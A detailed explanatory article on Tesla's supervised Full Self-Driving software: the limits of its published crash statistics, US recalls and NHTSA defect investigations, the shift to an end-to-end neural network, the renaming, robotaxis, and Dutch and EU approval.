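Tesla has the mileage data that NHTSA lacked. In 2023 it compared one crash with an airbag deployment per 3.2 million miles on FSD Beta with one crash per 0.6 million miles nationally. The ratio is 3.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.3. This would mean that FSD Beta cut crashes by about 80% if everything else about the two groups of miles were equal, but several things were not:

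- **Road type.** According to Tesla's later estimates, which Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examined, an average American vehicle goes 1.5 million miles between major collisions on highways and 505,000 elsewhere. Moving a driver from city streets to highways would triple the distance with no change in skill. FSD Beta began as city software, so this may have counted against it at first. By late 2025, highways made up most of its miles.
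- **Vehicle age.** The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, as Reuters (2026) reported. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes.
- **Driver.** People who can afford the option may have safer records or live where roads are better, and until November 2022 Tesla had also screened them with the Safety Score.
- **Human intervention.** If the software steers toward a pedestrian and the owner stops the car, the trip adds safe miles to the FSD total. The rate measures the software and its supervisor together.

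The combined rate is a reasonable measure for a product that requires a supervisor, but it does not measure how the software would perform alone, which a company needs to know before it removes the driver.

Tesla has since published more figures. Those below date from February 2026 and come from Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking. The last column, calculated from the others, is the FSD distance divided by each group's distance.

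| Group | Major collisions | Miles per major collision | FSD advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 5.3 million | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety | 16,131 | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety | 250 | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

Most of the eightfold advantage does not come from FSD. Teslas driven manually with active safety features already travel 3.3 times as far between collisions as the US average, so FSD accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.4. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one. Koopman made the same comparison with the company's November 2025 figures and got a factor of 1.8, though he doubted even that figure.

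The national figure is also flawed because it includes milder crashes than Tesla's own count. Tesla counts its own collisions when an airbag or similar device fires, but it builds the US average from crashes in which a tow truck removed at least one vehicle, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla said it chose this federal database because its crashes came closest in severity to the ones Tesla counts, but Reuters found that the same database also records airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid an earlier Tesla comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The claimed tenfold advantage for Autopilot and FSD fell to about threefold. Benedetti added that this did not make FSD three times safer, because the other differences remained.

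Tesla's strongest evidence is in *Article 39*, which separates types of road and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. Major collisions were 69% less frequent with FSD on arterial roads, 50% less frequent on urban collector roads and 40% less frequent on local streets. This comparison accounts for vehicle age and for much of the difference in road type. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the maneuver, and that the results show association, not causation. These gaps matter if owners switch the software off in rain, in crowded streets and before awkward turns, as the Delft interviews suggest, because the manual miles will then include more of the hard driving.

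Tesla also attributes a collision to FSD only if the software was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA makes carmakers report crashes if driver assistance was on in the last 30. A crash six seconds after a driver takes over from a bad maneuver would count in the federal records but not in Tesla's FSD rate. The wireless reporting gap could matter too, since Koopman knew of several fatal crashes from which Tesla said it had received no data. With 830 collisions, chance would shift the rate by only about 7% either way. The larger uncertainty is which miles and crashes Tesla counts. FSD with a supervisor may well be safer than the same car without it, but the published figures do not establish by how much, or rule out that easier driving explains the difference.

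Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labeled video from customers' cars. Some described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had not recognized people in a crosswalk. The reporters did not see the footage, and labelers see a disproportionate number of clips that show problems, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The accounts do suggest that Tesla has data that would help measure this. Screens in the Utah office displayed miles between driver interventions, a figure that one worker said went "up and down like the stock market".

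In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever tested Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they gave the agency until July 6 to answer and urged it to make companies report miles driven, fleet size, road type and crash severity. NHTSA had described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not as a means of comparing companies. Without mileage data, outsiders cannot check Tesla's crash rates or calculate their own.

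### Fatal crashes and redacted records

Single crashes can be as hard to interpret as the totals. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported on a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 near Vineland, New Jersey, and killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla told the government that the car's driver assistance was engaged, but redacted details of the crash. It is therefore unclear whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD (Supervised), and whether the software or the driver steered it across the median.

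Because of the 30-second rule, a federal record can list the software as "engaged" even if it was not driving at the moment of impact. The driver may have braked, steered or taken over by then, sometimes without realizing it. In its 2024 review, NHTSA found 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. It examined 55 of these in detail, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. Such a crash could be called driver error, because the driver turned the steering off, or a design fault, because the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA blamed the combination of an inattentive driver and the system's design.

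*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the federal records for July 2026 contain 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, the highest monthly total so far, and that four of them were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the same records. These counts combine Autopilot with FSD (Supervised), and they would tend to rise with use even if the software were improving. Senator Markey's office said that Tesla was the only company that routinely redacted such details as confidential business information. Investigators need the car's video and its log of steering, braking and warnings to establish who or what caused a particular crash, and the public records contain neither.

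## From the 2023 recall to FSD (Supervised)

Tesla recalled FSD Beta less than three months after opening it to every North American buyer. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about the software's behavior in four situations and asked the company to file a recall notice. On February 7, after repeated meetings with the agency, Tesla agreed to a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covered 362,758 vehicles that had the software or were about to receive it.

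Tesla wrote that in rare circumstances FSD Beta could break local traffic laws or customs before some drivers stepped in. The car could:

- drive or turn through an intersection on a light that had been yellow for some time
- appear to stop too briefly at a stop sign, especially when nobody else was at the intersection
- adjust its speed poorly where the limit changed, because of the signs it detected or the margin above the limit that the driver had set
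- change out of a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead.

The company knew of no injuries or deaths connected with these behaviors. It listed 18 warranty claims that might be related, but the earliest dated from May 2019, more than a year before FSD Beta existed.

Tesla stopped installing the software for owners who had requested it but not yet received it, and in March it began releasing the remedy as an over-the-air update. Musk objected to the word "recall" for such a fix. In the rolling-stop recall a year earlier, Tesla had switched off one setting, which any owner could confirm. This time it promised only to "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". It didn't say how often the car made these errors before the update or how often it should make them afterward, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether the remedy worked.

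Tesla repeated in the filing that FSD Beta was a Level 2 feature, but NHTSA had asked for a recall anyway. The driver's duty to correct the software did not exempt the software from vehicle defect law.

A larger recall in December 2023 covered about two million cars and dealt with how Autopilot monitored drivers. Tesla made the visual warnings more prominent and added attention checks for drivers who used Autopilot's steering away from highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. It also began suspending the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were enough, because some updated cars had since crashed. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

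### Version 12

By the end of 2023, Tesla was replacing much of the software that the February recall had corrected. Version 12 went to employees first and reached customers in early 2024.

In earlier versions, neural networks turned camera images into a description of the scene, including lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. Code written by engineers then determined much of what the car did. For version 12, Tesla trained a neural network to produce driving decisions from camera images. According to Tesla's release notes, this replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Highway driving stayed on the older software for several more months.

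A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values. During training, Tesla showed it video clips of human driving, compared its output with what the human had done, and adjusted the values to reduce the difference. The network could learn from these examples to stop at a red light, without an engineer writing a rule for it. It could also learn to respond to odd situations that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

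Faults were harder to trace in version 12 than in the older software. If the older software drove through a late yellow light, an engineer could look for the rule or threshold responsible, change it and test the result. In version 12, the cause might be spread across the network's values. To fix it, engineers had to collect more examples of the right behavior, retrain the network and check that it had not become worse at something else. During a live-streamed drive in August 2023, Musk had to stop a test version from setting off through a red light. He said Tesla would train the network on more video of traffic lights.

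Such side effects of retraining are called regressions, meaning that a new version fails at something the old one could do. Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a performance metric, and in July 2026 NHTSA asked the company to define the term and say whether the definition had changed.

### The change of name

Tesla renamed FSD Beta to FSD (Supervised) in version 12.3.3, released in spring 2024. It kept selling the option as "Full Self-Driving Capability" until September 2024, when it added "(Supervised)" to the sales name too.

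The software also became cheaper and easier to try. Tesla gave US owners with suitable cars a free month, cut the subscription from $199 to $99 a month, and reduced the purchase price from $12,000 to $8,000. The Safety Score had once kept many paying customers from using the software, but the free trials made it available to people who had never chosen to buy it.

Later in 2024, Tesla made the camera inside the car its main way of checking drivers' attention, with the steering wheel as a fallback when the camera did not have a good view of the driver. Drivers then had less need to tug the wheel, which owners had described to the Delft researchers as a hazard. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver has understood that the car is about to make a mistake. EVmagz reported that by December 2025, Musk was saying the latest version allowed texting in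 some driving situations.

The system was still classified as Level 2 after the name change, and the driver's job stayed the same. "Supervised" described that job more clearly than "Beta" had, but Tesla did not announce any safety threshold that the software had passed to lose the "Beta" label.

### Early access and the robotaxis

Tesla also kept testing new versions with selected owners. In June 2026 it sent v14 Lite, a version for cars with its older computer, to early-access owners before releasing it more widely. Releasing software in stages is sensible, since the faulty version 10.3 reached more than 11,000 cars within hours in 2021. But the early-access owners were still customers driving on public roads without a safety driver's training.

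Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with Model Y cars that had nobody in the driver's seat and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. By August 2026 the robotaxis were running a version of the software that customers did not yet have. Tesla's approach to software meant to run without a driver was therefore closer to other developers' usual practice, while owners continued to supervise the versions in their own cars.

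On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger cannot correct an error as an owner can. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that they met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis, about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceeded speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner linked to three videos, and the file listed no crashes (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate.

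### Low visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD after finding four crashes in which a car using the software had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covered both the Beta and Supervised versions, in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

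Tesla had begun removing radar from its driver assistance in 2021 and relying on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In several other crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA reported these findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on March 18, 2026, when it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of a defect investigation.

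By then it was examining nine crashes. Electrek reported that the analysis covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that the agency was looking at six more incidents that might be related.

A driver who sees glare or fog cannot tell how much of the road the software no longer detects. If no warning appears, the driver may reasonably think that the cameras are working well enough. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to step in.

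Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing the cameras' signal, which it called direct photon counting, eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

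NHTSA also learned that limits in Tesla's internal data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency thought this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low.

In its letter of July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked for the miles driven each month since July 2024 in each mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA's 2024 crash count lacked these figures, which would let the agency calculate crash rates without relying on Tesla's published rates. NHTSA defined the relevant crashes as those in which FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. Tesla's statistics use five seconds.

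The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA has not published the document, and its title, though suggestive, does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded or when.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened its second investigation of the software on October 7, 2025. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Owners had reported most of the incidents in complaints, which the agency had not yet verified.

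The most serious cases in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) involved red lights. The agency had six reports of crashes in which a car using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes injured people. In at least some cases, the car had apparently stopped completely, then moved off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the error was repeatable. Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

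Other owners reported that the car had crossed a double yellow line, entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. The agency also had 11 reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. In the February 2023 recall, Tesla had promised to improve a similar behavior. Version 12 had since replaced much of the code, so the new reports do not show that the 2023 remedy failed, but they suggest that a correction may not last when Tesla changes how the software makes decisions.

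NHTSA accepted that FSD was a Level 2 system whose driver remained fully responsible, but it decided to examine whether the software could "forestall the driver's supervision" by doing something unexpected. For example, a driver waiting at a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake and may have no time to stop the car if it suddenly moves off. Critics had raised this problem since 2021, and the agency was now treating it as a possible software defect.

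The count had risen to about 80 by December 2025, according to EVmagz: 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. NHTSA sent Tesla its questions that month in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla asked for more time, saying it was answering three large requests at once and still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of the answers to February 23. Neither this investigation nor the one into low visibility is known to have closed or led to a recall by early December 2026.

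### The name in California

California's regulators were more concerned with what Tesla called the software than with its errors. In December 2025, the state's DMV ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled the public. The DMV could have suspended Tesla's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but it first gave the company 60 days to correct its marketing.

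Tesla replied that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem, and that its California sales would continue. The absence of such customers is a weak defense of a product's name, because people who misunderstand the product may not know they do. Tesla nevertheless stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's license. Tesla went to court that month to overturn the finding.

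### Approval in Europe

European owners got the software more than five years after the first Americans. In the European Union, a vehicle authority must approve such a system before a company can release it. The Dutch authority, RDW, granted Tesla provisional approval on April 10, 2026, according to Finland's transport agency (Traficom, 2026). The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other EU countries could choose to recognize it.

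RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving with the system, and its own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. It compared test cars using FSD (Supervised) with recent Teslas without it, which avoided comparing new cars with much older ones. The test drivers may still have supervised the system more carefully than ordinary owners would, and RDW did not release the underlying data, citing commercial confidentiality.

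After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report every month instead of every year. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents", an average of about 600 kilometers per car. At the rate Tesla publishes for American drivers using FSD, there would be about three major collisions over that distance. The Dutch result is encouraging, but RDW did not define a "relevant" incident, and the distance is short for measuring rare crashes.

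RDW's claims about safety also varied. When it announced the approval, RDW said strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe". That month it also rejected allegations that Tesla had supplied misleading safety data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

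The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, challenged the decision within a week. It objected to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start maneuvers on their own. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it argued that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming international rules for driver assistance.

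Other governments objected to the name and to a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Germany offered to support approval across the EU if Tesla changed the name and reduced the margin to 10%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Tesla did both, and in October it began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) linked the new name to years of criticism that the company had oversold the system as self-driving.

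RDW approved the software changes on November 3, Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The new name would appear on the car's screen and in the manual, and the speed margin would reset to zero each time the driver started the car. In the United States, the software was still called FSD (Supervised).

Nearly a dozen countries, including Italy, had followed the Dutch approval by late November. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that a committee of member states had postponed its meeting from December 1 to December 15. France said on December 4 that it would vote in favor, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

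### Checking before or after release

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if it later sees signs of a defect. This let Tesla release FSD Beta in 2020 without federal approval and improve it quickly, but it also exposed people to faults while the agency gathered evidence. More than two years passed between the fatal crash of November 2023 and the engineering analysis, and Tesla replaced the software several times in that period. Owners may therefore be driving a different version by the time investigators understand how an earlier one failed.

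The European process gave regulators more influence because Tesla needed their permission. Germany could ask for a lower speed margin without first showing that the higher one had caused a crash. But RDW had approved the 50% margin in April, and Tesla reduced it only after other countries objected. How strict an advance check is depends on what the first authority will accept and whether the others have a vote.

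Europe's wait for supervised FSD either deprived people of years of protection or spared them years of risk, depending on whether the system prevents crashes. Waiting also gave Europe's regulators a chance to learn from failures on American roads, although RDW warned that the two regions' software versions are not directly comparable. For the same reason, a good record in the Netherlands would not settle NHTSA's questions about the cars in the United States.
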